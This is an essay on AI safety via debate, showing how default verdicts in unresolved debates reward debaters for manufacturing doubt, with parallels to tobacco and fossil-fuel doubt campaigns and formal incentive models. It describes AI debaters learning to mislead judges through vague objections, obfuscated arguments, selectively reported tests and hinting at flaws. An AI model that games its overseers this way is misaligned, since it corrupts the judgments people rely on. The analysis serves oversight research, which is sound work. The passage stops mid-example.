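# Manufactured doubt in AI debate when unresolved contests fall back on a default verdict

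## How an AI debate reaches a verdict, and what happens when it does not

In AI safety research, debate is a way to train or test AI models. Two models argue about a question in front of a judge who knows less about it than they do. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, names a winner, and the training process rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Researchers hope debate will let people supervise AI systems on questions they cannot check alone, such as whether a very long proof is correct or a change to a large program is safe.

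Some debates end before the judge has enough reason to decide the question on its merits. The verdict in an unresolved debate like this comes from a default, which may be a written rule or the judge's habit. The debater the default favours gains by keeping the question open, with or without good grounds for doubt. Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that a debater raises because it helps their case, beyond what their own evidence warrants.

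### The debate game

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, argue that supervising a system gets harder as its abilities exceed the overseer's, and that overseers of sufficiently powerful systems will need help from AI. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, had already described one form of such help. Two debaters see a question or a proposed action, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Because the debates are meant to shape the model's answers during training, the trained model can answer without debating.

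Their example is a choice of holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they no longer expect to change the judge's mind. The judge has heard only one line of argument from an enormous tree of possible ones, but if both debaters chose their strongest replies, its outcome is evidence about the whole tree.

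All of this rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the claim as an empirical matter, though they support it with an analogy from complexity theory. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that outputs 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). If Alice makes one statement x about a question q and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can secure a win exactly when

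∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when she can find a statement that survives every possible reply. With more turns the formula grows more layers, and with a number of turns that grows polynomially with the question, perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes many problems far too hard for the judge alone. But H returns a 1 or a 0 for every input. The formal model has no judge who cannot tell, so whatever H outputs on an exchange it cannot assess is already a default.

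Later work identified two conditions for this hope. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), it depends on models' skill at refuting arguments keeping pace with their skill at making them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

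There is some evidence that debate can work in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as judge. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 74.7% with a critic, against 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution and 77.3% when an automatic answer checker replaced the judge. The gain at the peak is small, but the judge's verdicts also kept tracking the truth for much longer with a critic present, which matters more for the original hope. However, each problem had a single checkable answer, and Kenton and colleagues caution that results may differ in fuzzier subjects.

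In competitive debate, debaters lose credit for every opposing argument they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues also gave their game a different rule, under which a debater need only show a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many others the opponent gave. Short debates depend on this rule because the debaters cannot visit every branch of the tree, so they must be able to pick the most contentious point and let the result there count for the rest. The rule fits badly where a case combines many weak pieces of evidence, since almost any single piece is open to attack. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it.

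The rule applies to flaws that somebody has demonstrated. It leaves open what the judge should do with an alleged flaw that neither debater can confirm or rule out.

### Two answers, or one answer and a critic

In the original game, both debaters put forward an answer, and they may choose the same one. Many experiments instead give the two debaters different answers to defend. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, describes one such design. The debaters, but not the judge, have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and they can show the judge certified quotations from it. A debater who says only that the story is hard to interpret weakens their own answer as well as their opponent's, and the judge still has to choose between them.

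In a proposer-critic debate, the proposer offers one answer and the critic argues against it. This format suits any task with a single piece of work to check. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's reward r was the share of the judge's votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. They sampled the judge's verdict eight times for each debate, so six votes for the proposer gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

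It is also lopsided by construction, because the critic has no rival answer to defend and its reward (penalties for length and format aside) comes entirely from votes against the proposal. This gives the critic a reason to find the error in a wrong proposal, as the designer wants, but also a reason to object to a right one, since agreeing gives up any votes an objection might have won. The order of turns can add to the imbalance. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) notes that the debater who speaks second in each round may have an advantage, because nobody can answer its last rebuttal. In the shortest protocol that Kenton and colleagues used, the critic speaks last, while a longer version gives the proposer a reply.

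Suppose a software team uses this kind of debate to vet changes to its code. The proposer submits a patch that fixes a bug in the code that reads uploaded files, and says the patch opens no security hole. The critic says it might, because the new code handles file lengths differently and a malformed file could perhaps make it overwrite memory it should not touch. After these opening statements, the judge puts the chance that the proposer is right at 90%. Both sides make further statements but demonstrate nothing, and the judge is still at 90% when the debate reaches its limit.

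If the critic had produced a file that made the program overwrite its memory, that flaw alone would have settled the debate. Without one, the team must decide what to do with a patch that is probably safe. The decision depends on the default verdict and on the acceptance threshold, which is the credence a judge must reach before accepting a proposal. A credence of 90% may be plenty for a change to a menu colour but too little for code that strangers can reach over the internet.

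### Five defaults

Designers do not always write down the default. In their debates, Kenton and colleagues told the judge to name the proposer if the final answer was correct and the critic if it was incorrect. The judge had to name one of the two, and the instructions gave no general rule for what to do when unsure. An unsure judge therefore falls back on habit, and over many thousands of debates, training rewards whichever debater that habit favours.

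The strictest default is for the judge to reject whatever the proposer has not established. Kenton and colleagues included one narrow rule of this kind in their instructions, under which the judge must count a solution as incorrect if it cites an advanced result without a complete proof, even if the result is true. If rejection is the default for the patch, the team turns down a change that its own judge thinks is 90% likely to be safe. The critic only has to keep the question open. A burden of proof is a rule that sets which side loses an unsettled question and how much that side must show, and here the proposer carries it.

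The opposite default accepts a claim unless it is refuted. Irving and colleagues describe an informal game in which human debaters argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge. If Alice claims that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows otherwise, he can win by revealing it. If he doesn't, he has in effect admitted that she is right. His silence is good evidence because checking a pixel is easy and settles the question. Checking a patch for security holes is hard and may not settle whether it is safe. Under this default the patch is still accepted if nobody refutes it, so confusion now benefits the proposer, who may do well with an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion with a flaw that neither debater can locate.

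A third possibility is that the judge goes with a prior belief. One of the concerns Irving and colleagues list is belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Model judges have biases too, some of them unrelated to the subject. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports that judges often favour an answer because it appears first or second, and do so more in debate than in other protocols. The patch would probably go in under this default too, but for a different reason. If the judge's 90% mostly reflects a belief that patches are usually fine, the judge would have approved the patch without the debate.

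An unresolved debate can also end in a coin flip or a tie. In the short-story design, a judge who learns nothing from the debate and guesses will be right half the time, so *Empirical Progress on Debate* uses 50% as the baseline. Averaging a judge's votes can unintentionally have the same effect, since a four-to-four split gives each debater a score of 0.5. An even split favors the debater who is behind. If the judge is at 90% for the other side, the critic of the patch would do much better under a rule that sent every unsettled case to a coin flip.

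Finally, when the debate concerns an action, an unresolved debate may leave things as they are. If nobody has installed a patch yet, this has the same effect as rejecting it, and the old code keeps running with the fault that the patch was meant to repair. But if the team installed the patch last week and is debating whether to remove it, the same evidence and the same objection lead to the opposite result, because continued doubt leaves the patch in place and the critic loses. Whether doubt helps the critic therefore depends on the current state, which is not necessarily the safer one.

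### Honest and manufactured doubt

A debater can raise doubt honestly. Suppose two critics of the patch both tell the judge that a malformed file might overwrite memory. One has followed the file-reading code into an outside library that it could not fully trace, and puts the chance of a hole at one in four. The other has traced the same path to the end, found the length check that blocks the problem, and puts the chance at one in a hundred. Only the second is manufacturing doubt, but both can use the same sentence because "might" is compatible with either estimate. The difference lies in their private reasoning. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, for example, each debater reasoned at length before writing, and neither the judge nor the opponent saw that reasoning.

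The judge could ask for specifics, but that does not reliably separate honest critics from dishonest ones. An honest critic is unsure because it could not trace something, so it may have little to add. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a version of this in debates between people over physics problems. In some debates, a dishonest debater gives a long argument with a hidden error, and the honest opponent knows that something is wrong but cannot say where. In others, the long argument is sound, and the dishonest opponent claims that there must be an error somewhere. The two cases look almost the same to the judge, so a judge who ignores every objection that fails to locate a flaw will side with the dishonest debater in the first.

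Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater read the other's activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it works. They expected this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute". But a proposer who knows that the critic is bluffing must still persuade the judge.

Manufactured doubt also does not require a model that sets out to deceive. Training reinforces whatever the critic wrote in the debates it won. If vague warnings win against sound patches, they will become more common, and the reward does not depend on the critic's own estimate of the risk. Instructions can also blur the line between honest and manufactured doubt. In one prompt, Kenton and colleagues told their critic that if it could find no error, it should direct the judge to the part of the solution most in need of attention and not suggest that the solution was correct, since it might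 have missed a mistake. This is defensible advice for a careful reviewer, but a judge that mistakes the pointer for a claim of error will lower its estimate of the solution even though the critic found nothing wrong.

How much a bare objection should change a judge's view depends on how selective the critic is. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested proposer-critic debate on code and logic tasks, without training the debaters against each other. Debate helped only when the critic could tell correct answers from incorrect ones better than the judge could from the answer alone. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening stance, and rebuttals made no difference. So the fact that a good critic objects can itself be informative. But if the critic objects to everything, its objections carry no information, and the judge of the patch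 would have no reason to change its initial view.

For questions that a debate cannot settle, Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. They illustrate this with a board game that may take more than 100 moves to decide. Alice claims that it will, then plays to delay while Bob tries to win quickly. Her claim stands unless Bob wins within 100 moves, which would show that the question was decidable. This test works if both play perfectly, but if they don't, Alice's success may show only that she is good at delaying. Irving and colleagues also saw a danger that the best strategy in a debate would be to argue that nobody can know anything, and they thought designers could only partly detect this problem. Designers would notice constant pleas of ignorance, but they might miss a case where a debater should have admitted ignorance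 and the opponent could not prove it.

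## How the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used doubt to delay regulation

When the software team debated whether to remove a patch it had already installed, continued doubt kept the patch in place. Doubt likewise helped cigarette makers in the 1950s and oil companies in the 1990s, because their products were already on sale and governments were unlikely to restrict them until somebody proved them harmful. In the terms of AI debate, the scientists who warned of harm were the proposers, the industries were the critics, and the default while the debate stayed unresolved was that sales continued.

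### No proof, and no denial

In December 1952, *Reader's Digest* ran an article on smoking called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year, doctors at the Sloan-Kettering hospital found that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. The heads of six large American tobacco companies turned to the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. At a meeting in December 1953, they agreed to use science to counter the scientific evidence against smoking, as Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner recount in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018).

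Their first public step was "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers on 4 January 1954. *TIRC Announced* reproduces the text, in which the companies claimed there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They added that the authorities disagreed about the cause, that research pointed to many possible causes, and that the statistics cited against smoking could apply just as well to other aspects of modern life. They also promised to fund research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

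The companies said they believed their products were not injurious to health, but they offered no evidence. They did not need any, because the rest of the advertisement would have convinced a reader only that the question was open, and that was enough to keep cigarettes on the market.

A 1969 internal marketing proposal at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson contained the line "Doubt is our product", which SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes. The proposal described doubt as the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and a way to establish a controversy. It recommended printing text about smoking and disease inside cigarette advertisements, and the company tested such advertisements for its KOOL brand on focus groups. The phrase has become a label for this strategy, and Michaels adapted it for the title of *Doubt is their product* (2005).

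Fred Panzer was a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body. In a 1972 memo to the institute's president, quoted by SourceWatch, he wrote that the industry had relied for nearly twenty years on a "holding strategy" that consisted partly of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". A denial would have given the companies a claim to defend. According to the extract in *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge*, Panzer saw the strategy at work in litigation, politics and public opinion. Creating doubt was also enough in court, where the injured smoker had to prove the case.

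Decades later, the companies argued in court that everybody had known smoking was dangerous but nobody had proof. The historian Robert Proctor described this defence in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). By this reasoning, a smoker who started in 1962 and later developed lung cancer had only himself to blame, and the companies could excuse their own conduct because the danger had not been proven.

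### Raising the standard and widening the question

Panzer's holding strategy kept the public's confidence below the level that would lead to action. Raising that level has the same effect. UCSF (2001) describes research by Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz into a series of seminars on "Good Epidemiology Practices", held in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China between 1994 and 2000. The seminars looked independent, but internal documents connected the tobacco company Philip Morris to all of them. Ong and Glantz concluded that the company was trying to shape the standards of epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, to prevent further restrictions on smoking. Stricter standards can be good science, but they can also make adequate evidence inadequate without any new finding, just as a higher acceptance threshold can get a patch rejected when the judge still thinks it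 is 90% likely to be safe.

The tobacco industry also paid for research into other causes of lung cancer. Weatherall and colleagues give the example of Wilhelm Hueper, a National Cancer Institute scientist whose work on asbestos the industry supported. Hueper's research was sound, and asbestos does cause lung cancer. This doesn't show that cigarettes are safe, since a disease can have several causes, but it gave the companies another possible cause to cite whenever a smoker got lung cancer.

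Sound research by people with no link to the industry was just as useful to it. In 1954 the new committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised findings favourable to tobacco and questioned the others. Panzer listed the call for more study as part of the same strategy, with the industry encouraging "objective scientific research" as the only way to settle the health question. This call was hard to object to, and because the companies did not name a result that would satisfy them, they could repeat it after any number of studies. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* describes the outcome as endless research in place of action. Project Syndicate's *Manufacturing scientific uncertainty* adds that arguing about the science also crowds out the argument about policy, and can postpone for years the cost of protecting people.

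Doubt counts as manufactured only if the companies raised more of it than their own evidence warranted. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that they did. Their account draws on papers released through lawsuits in the 1990s. As Weatherall and colleagues summarise it, the industry's internal research had already linked smoking to health risks when the campaign began. In August 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled against the companies in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*. The case treated two claims in the Frank Statement, a 1954 advertisement, as central to a fraudulent scheme: that the evidence against smoking was insufficient, and that the industry would sponsor independent research and disclose what it found. In 2009 an appeals court upheld part of the ruling and vacated part, according to the litigation history in the *Surgeon General's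 Report* from HHS, the US health department.

### The same approach to climate science

In December 1997, governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Within months, representatives of Exxon, Chevron, the electricity company Southern Company and several conservative and libertarian groups had drafted a response for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. Climate Files' *1998 American Petroleum Institute Global Climate Science Communications Team Action Plan* describes a budget of several million dollars over several years and lists the media, policy makers and teachers among the audiences.

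Like Panzer's strategy, the American Petroleum Institute's *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* aimed to hold a position. Its goal was for most Americans to recognise "significant uncertainties" in climate science, and so raise questions among members of Congress and others who would decide the country's course. This did not require anyone to believe that emissions were harmless. In a passage quoted by AP's *Climate disinformation leaves lasting mark as world heats*, the plan said there might never be a moment to declare victory unless climate change became a "non-issue".

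The plan had precedents. Geoffrey Supran, who studies the fossil-fuel industry's communications, told the Senate Budget Committee that Exxon had set out in 1988 and 1989 to emphasise uncertainty about the greenhouse effect. In 1991, coal and electricity companies aimed to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". Supran also cited a 1989 Exxon memo that recommended more emphasis on the costs and political realities of acting. Arguing about costs is different from casting doubt on the science, because someone can fully accept the science and still think a policy costs too much.

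In 2002 the pollster Frank Luntz gave Republican politicians similar advice. He warned in a memo that public opinion would change if people came to think the science was settled, and urged the politicians to keep the lack of scientific certainty at the centre of the debate.

Critics exposed the 1998 plan much faster than they had exposed the tobacco papers. The *New York Times* obtained a leaked copy that year, and the Congressional Record (1998) for 27 April contains a speech attacking the oil companies for spending millions to convince people that the science was weak. But a listener who learned that the companies had a motive to exaggerate the uncertainty still would not have known how much there was.

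### How real results can mislead

Weatherall and colleagues tested whether selectively sharing true findings could mislead people even if nobody did bad science. They built a computer simulation of a network of scientists comparing two actions. Action A works half the time. Action B works slightly more often, with probability 0.5 + ε, but the scientists do not know whether it is slightly better or worse than A. In each round, those who favour B test it n times and share the results with their neighbours. Everyone then updates their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

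The simulation also has policy makers, who run no tests themselves. Each one listens to k of the K scientists and begins with a credence in B between 0 and 0.5. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and sends the policy makers only those in which B did badly. No one invents data or stops the scientists from publishing. Under many settings, the scientists became almost certain that B was better while the policy makers became almost certain that it was worse.

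A rough calculation from the model's formulas shows why. If B works 55% of the time and 20 scientists each test it ten times a round, each success multiplies a policy maker's odds in favour of B by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same amount. Only the difference between successes and failures therefore matters. On average, a study has one more success than failures, so a policy maker who listens to ten scientists hears about ten more successes than failures. But about 26% of ten-test studies contain more failures than successes. The propagandist has around five of these to share each round, and together they contain about 16 more failures than successes. The policy maker therefore receives about six more failures than successes overall and moves towards the wrong answer. If the same policy maker listened to all 20 scientists, their surplus of about 20 successes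 would outweigh the propagandist's 16 failures.

Weatherall and colleagues describe the process as a tug of war. Averaged over a round, a policy maker's credence B_t changes according to

B_(t+1) = Y_P × Y_S × B_t,

where Y_S, the effect of the scientists, is always above 1 and Y_P, the effect of the propagandist, is always below 1. If the product is below 1, delay helps the propagandist, because every further round of research supplies more misleading results to share. Slow agreement among scientists can be good for science, since it keeps a community from settling too early on a wrong theory. In this model, the same slowness can be bad for the public.

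Larger studies protected policy makers better than more studies did. With 100 tests per study instead of ten, the share that wrongly favours A falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 it falls below one in a thousand. Adding scientists did not generally help policy makers who still listened to the same number of them, because the extra scientists gave the propagandist more results that favoured A by chance. In a second version, the propagandist ran its own studies and published only the convenient ones. It did best by splitting its tests into the smallest possible studies. With resources for 1,000 tests, it could run 1,000 studies of one test each and publish every failure, about 450 of them if B works 55% of the time. A single study of 1,000 tests would almost always have favoured B, leaving it nothing to publish.

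The policy makers in the model take each result at face value, as if nobody had selected it. In the main version, they also count a study twice when it reaches them from both a scientist and the propagandist. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist but did not change the general pattern. Policy makers who knew about the selection could discount what the propagandist sent. Weatherall and colleagues suggest studying how, but they warn that some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can lead to lasting polarisation.

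### When doubt is worth paying for

In the simulation, the propagandist pays nothing to share whatever it finds. Bramoullé and Orset (2015), in *Manufacturing Doubt*, asked how much doubt a firm would buy if it had to pay for it. Their model has a polluting industry, scientists who assign probability p to the pollution being harmful, and citizens who listen to both. The government sets the pollution limit that would be best if the citizens' belief, q, were correct, so the industry gets a looser limit whenever it lowers q.

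It does so by paying for evidence that the pollution is harmless. Citizens wrongly treat this evidence as if it came from independent scientists. If the industry buys m units of it, their belief becomes

q = p / (p + (1 − p)a^m),

where a measures how reliable a scientific experiment is: the chance that it gives the right answer divided by the chance that it gives the wrong one. Each unit of industry evidence divides the citizens' odds of harm by a.

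Bramoullé and Orset found that the industry's best policy depends on what scientists believe. If scientists think harm is unlikely, the industry spends nothing, because citizens are not worried. Once scientists' belief in harm passes a certain level, the industry spends just enough to hold citizens' belief at a fixed target, and spends more as scientists become surer. At a second, higher level, it stops spending. In one of their examples, experiments are right 64.7% of the time, the target is 30%, and the industry stops when scientists are 97% sure. By the formula above, holding citizens at 30% takes about 1.4 units of evidence when scientists are at 50%, 5 units at 90%, and just over 7 at 97%. When the industry stops, citizens' belief jumps from 30% to 97%, although scientists' belief has barely changed.

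Under this formula, when scientists are nearly certain, the first few reports hardly move the public, and only a large campaign makes a difference. The industry therefore pays for a large campaign or none at all, which is why it stops suddenly. Bramoullé and Orset think this could help explain why interest groups sometimes reverse their official positions abruptly, as they did on tobacco.

In this model, more reliable experiments bring scientists to the truth faster, but they also make citizens trust anything that looks like an experiment, including the industry's reports. The industry therefore finds it worthwhile to create doubt over a wider range of scientific beliefs. A government that cares only about how well off citizens think they are may fund research because the results help the industry create doubt. An independent funding agency limits the damage. When scientists started out 90%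 sure of harm, welfare under such an agency was about 53% of the best achievable level, compared with about 10% when the government controlled the funding. *Manufacturing doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2018), the journal version, adds a condition under which the industry misleads the public more if the government taxes emissions than if it caps them.

Neither model includes a formal default. In Bramoullé and Orset's model, the government tightens its limit a little whenever public belief rises a little. Weatherall and colleagues model beliefs but not the decision, though their policy makers start out inclined against B. In both models, the industry therefore has to do more than the tobacco companies had to. If a government acts only on proof, an industry can leave the public quite worried and still avoid regulation.

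### Whether the campaigns worked

The companies' intentions are easier to show than their effects. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco campaign helped cause the long delay in regulation, and Brandt, in *Inventing conflicts of interest*, likewise concludes that it undercut public health efforts. But Weatherall and colleagues point out that change might have been slow anyway, because smoking was part of everyday life, including for doctors and legislators, and tobacco companies gave politicians a lot of money. The simulation shows that selective sharing can produce a gap between scientific and public opinion, but not how much of the actual gap came from the campaign. Weatherall and colleagues rely on the historical record to connect the simulated result to the real campaign.

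In his memo, Panzer, an industry insider, called the strategy brilliant and credited it with helping to win important battles. He was proposing a new campaign, so he had a reason to say the existing strategy was no longer enough, but he had little reason to invent past successes when writing to a president who knew the history.

Bramoullé and Orset cite a broader review in which the European Environment Agency found many cases where governments ignored early warnings that later proved right, and far fewer where they acted on warnings that proved wrong. Doubt that generally favours inaction would produce this imbalance, but so could ordinary caution about costly rules, without any campaign. Those planning the climate campaign in 1998 intended to measure public opinion before it began and again as it went on. These measurements would have shown whether opinion was changing, but not whether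 the campaign was the cause.

The effect also depended on the journalists who passed the message on. *Manufacturing doubt* (2009), a study of journalists, found that their use of an industry's claims about scientific uncertainty varied mainly with how they saw their role and their audience, though their knowledge of the science also seemed to matter. Many journalists believed that fairness required them to present both sides, and the Fairness Doctrine legally required American broadcasters to do so from 1949 to 1987. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used this rule to get its preferred research on air.

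### The risk to honest dissent

Scientists who disagree with a consensus also point to uncertainty and ask for more research. Critics who dismiss their doubts as manufactured may silence someone who is right. The label is also loose. *Controversy over uncertainty argumentation scholarship and public debate about science* (2010) discusses a paper by Marcus Paroske, who called the denial of the scientific consensus on AIDS in South Africa a version of "manufactured controversy", although the source he cited for the term did not contain it. He described arguments that "exploit inherent uncertainty and urge delay", a description that could also fit an honest scientist with a sound objection to a rushed policy.

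One reply is that the case against the tobacco companies rests on the gap between their public statements and their own research, which anyone can now check in the documents, and not on what they argued. Judging companies by that gap protects honest dissenters, but it requires evidence about what people privately knew, and in the tobacco case much of that evidence took four decades to emerge. Even then it can be unclear. Papers filed next to the 1969 marketing proposal describe the link between smoking and cancer as a "false conviction" based on rumour. Whoever wrote that may have believed it while working on a campaign that the company's own knowledge did not justify.

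Another reply is to criticize the selection of evidence rather than the scientists. Hueper did nothing wrong by studying asbestos, and in the simulation every researcher is honest. The remedy is then to show people all the studies instead of silencing some of the researchers. This seems to me the better reply for most purposes, because it doesn't require judging anyone's sincerity.

It does not help when a person raises a doubt without offering evidence, because the only question then is how far to trust the speaker. Dissent also has value beyond the individual case, since scientists who agree too quickly can settle on the wrong theory. A rule that discouraged every unproven objection to stop people who abuse dissent would lose that benefit.

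### From public campaigns to AI debate

The tobacco companies inherited a default that suited them, whereas the designer of an AI debate can choose the default. The two sides in a debate are also more evenly matched. Suppose the critic of the patch runs 200 malformed files through the new code, three of them trigger an odd but harmless warning, and the critic tells the judge about only those three. This would work in Weatherall and colleagues' simulation, because the policy makers never learn what the propagandist left out. In a debate, a proposer who has the same test log can show the judge the other 197 results and explain the three warnings. If only the critic has the log, the proposer can't do this, and the critic can run many small tests and report only the ones that look bad.

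A designer can also let the judge ask questions, which the policy makers in the simulation cannot do. For example, the judge of the patch could ask how many files the critic tested. Questions help most when the answers can be checked, and less when the critic has no tests to disclose.

Equal speaking time is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who shared one result for each side in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random, and never faster. An AI debate has a fixed length, so a judge who moves slowly towards the right answer may not reach it in time. A good opponent can reduce this problem by telling the judge how the evidence divides overall, which the journalist does not do.

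The industry in Bramoullé and Orset's model has no organised opponent. They expect that a rival environmental lobby would push the industry to spend more on doubt, but could also lead it to give up at a lower level of scientific certainty. Which effect would be stronger in an AI debate depends on how easily the proposer can answer each objection.

Training can also make manufactured doubt harder to detect, because it can produce the strategy without anyone planning it. The tobacco companies planned theirs and tested it with polls and focus groups. In AI debate, an investigator may find no equivalent of the 1969 proposal. Developers can save a debater's private reasoning, whereas the public had no access to the companies' private reasoning in 1954. But if a critic has learned to object by habit, its reasoning may never include an estimate of how likely the flaw is.

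In Bramoullé and Orset's model, an industry stops producing doubt when the scientific consensus becomes too expensive to overcome. The AI critic can raise another objection to the patch with almost no effort, so it has no such stopping point, even if it rates the patch 99% likely to be safe.

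## What an unresolved debate is worth to each side

Because objections are so easy to produce, how many an AI critic raises depends on how much it gains from them. That gain depends on how sure the judge must be before accepting a proposal and on how much of the reward the critic receives when a debate ends unresolved.

### How much doubt a rejection takes

Let p be the judge's credence that the patch is safe. Accepting it risks a false acceptance, at cost A, and rejecting it risks a false rejection, at cost R. The expected cost of accepting is (1 − p)A and the expected cost of rejecting is pR, so the judge should accept when p is at least

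t = A / (A + R).

The acceptance threshold t is 50% if accepting a patch with a security hole is as bad as rejecting a sound one, 75% if it is three times as bad, and 95% if it is nineteen times as bad. A judge who is 90% confident that the patch is sound therefore accepts it in the first two cases and rejects it in the third.

The doubt a critic has to create is easier to see in odds. A credence of 90% that the patch is safe is odds of 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, an objection divides those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the judge would be to hear it if the patch were unsafe than if it were safe. If the threshold is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, the critic needs a ratio of 9 to bring the judge down to it. If it is 75%, or 3 to 1, a ratio of 3 is enough. If it is 95%, or 19 to 1, the patch falls short without any objection, and the proposer has to supply evidence with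 a ratio of a little over 2 in the patch's favour.

The likelihood ratio of an objection depends on its content and on how often the critic objects to safe and unsafe patches. If the critic objects to 90% of unsafe patches and 30% of safe ones, the fact that it objected, ignoring the content, has a ratio of 3. If it objects to both equally often, the ratio is 1.

Weak objections can also add up. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a formal model of debate in which the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence are multiplied. Two objections with a ratio of 3 each would then count as much as one with a ratio of 9. But they should count for less if the critic picked them from a long list of suspicions and left out the ones that proved unfounded. The judge in this model ignores that kind of selection, as the policy makers did in Weatherall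 and colleagues' simulation.

### The critic's share of an unresolved debate

In the original game that Irving and colleagues describe, each debater maximises its probability of winning. An unresolved debate also needs a value. Let u be the critic's reward for one, on a scale where a rejection is worth 1 and an acceptance is worth 0. Then u is 1 if the default verdict is rejection, 0 if it is acceptance, and 0.5 if a coin flip decides. When the judge's habit sets the default, u can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as it could under the vote-sharing reward that Kenton and colleagues used. If the judge applies an acceptance threshold strictly, u is either 0 or 1. For example, a debate stuck at 90% gives the critic 0 if the threshold is 75% and 1 if it is 95%.

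Take an invented case in which the patch is sound and the critic has two ways to argue. It can allege a specific flaw, which the proposer usually refutes, so that this direct attack wins 10% of the time and loses the rest. Or it can raise general doubt, which wins only 5% of the time but leaves another 40% of debates unresolved. Doubt then pays

0.05 + 0.40u.

That is 0.45 if u is 1, 0.25 if u is 0.5, and 0.05 if u is 0. Direct attack is worth 0.10 whatever u is, so doubt is the better choice whenever u exceeds 0.125. Even a coin flip (u = 0.5), which looks neutral, makes doubt worth two and a half times as much as direct attack.

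More generally, if direct attack wins with probability d, and doubt wins with probability w and leaves a share q of debates unresolved, doubt pays better when

u > (d − w) / q.

A designer can therefore discourage doubt by lowering u or q. If the proposer became good enough at answering vague objections that only 10% of these debates stayed open, the critic would prefer doubt only if u were above 0.5. At 5%, no default would make doubt the better choice.

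A high u can also make the critic less useful on patches that are unsafe. Suppose a hole is real but subtle, so that a specific allegation wins 60% of the time, while a vague warning wins 20% of the time and leaves the debate unresolved 50% of the time. The vague warning has the higher expected score once u exceeds 0.8. Under a strict default of rejection, a critic that has found the hole therefore scores better by hinting at it than by explaining it, and the team rejects the patch without learning what to fix.

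In a zero-sum debate, the proposer receives 1 − u for an unresolved outcome, so lowering u to deter the critic gives the proposer more reason to cause confusion. Suppose a proposer with an unsafe patch wins 20% of the time with a plain defence, while a confusing defence wins 10% of the time and leaves 40% of debates unresolved. Confusion has the higher expected reward when 1 − u exceeds 0.25, which means u is below 0.75. With these figures, u has to be under 0.125 to deter the critic from manufacturing doubt and over 0.75 to deter the proposer from confusion, so no single value does both. The designer would have to reduce the number of unresolved debates, or abandon the zero-sum rule and give both debaters a low reward when a debate is unresolved.

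### The most a lone critic could achieve

The win rates above are made up. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out a limit on how far someone can sway a judge purely by choosing what evidence to gather. The limit does not depend on guessed win rates, but it assumes that the judge reasons perfectly and knows exactly what that person wants.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. With a complete investigation, the judge convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better by choosing an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three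 in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, so the judge gives each of these 60 defendants a 50% chance of being guilty and convicts them all.

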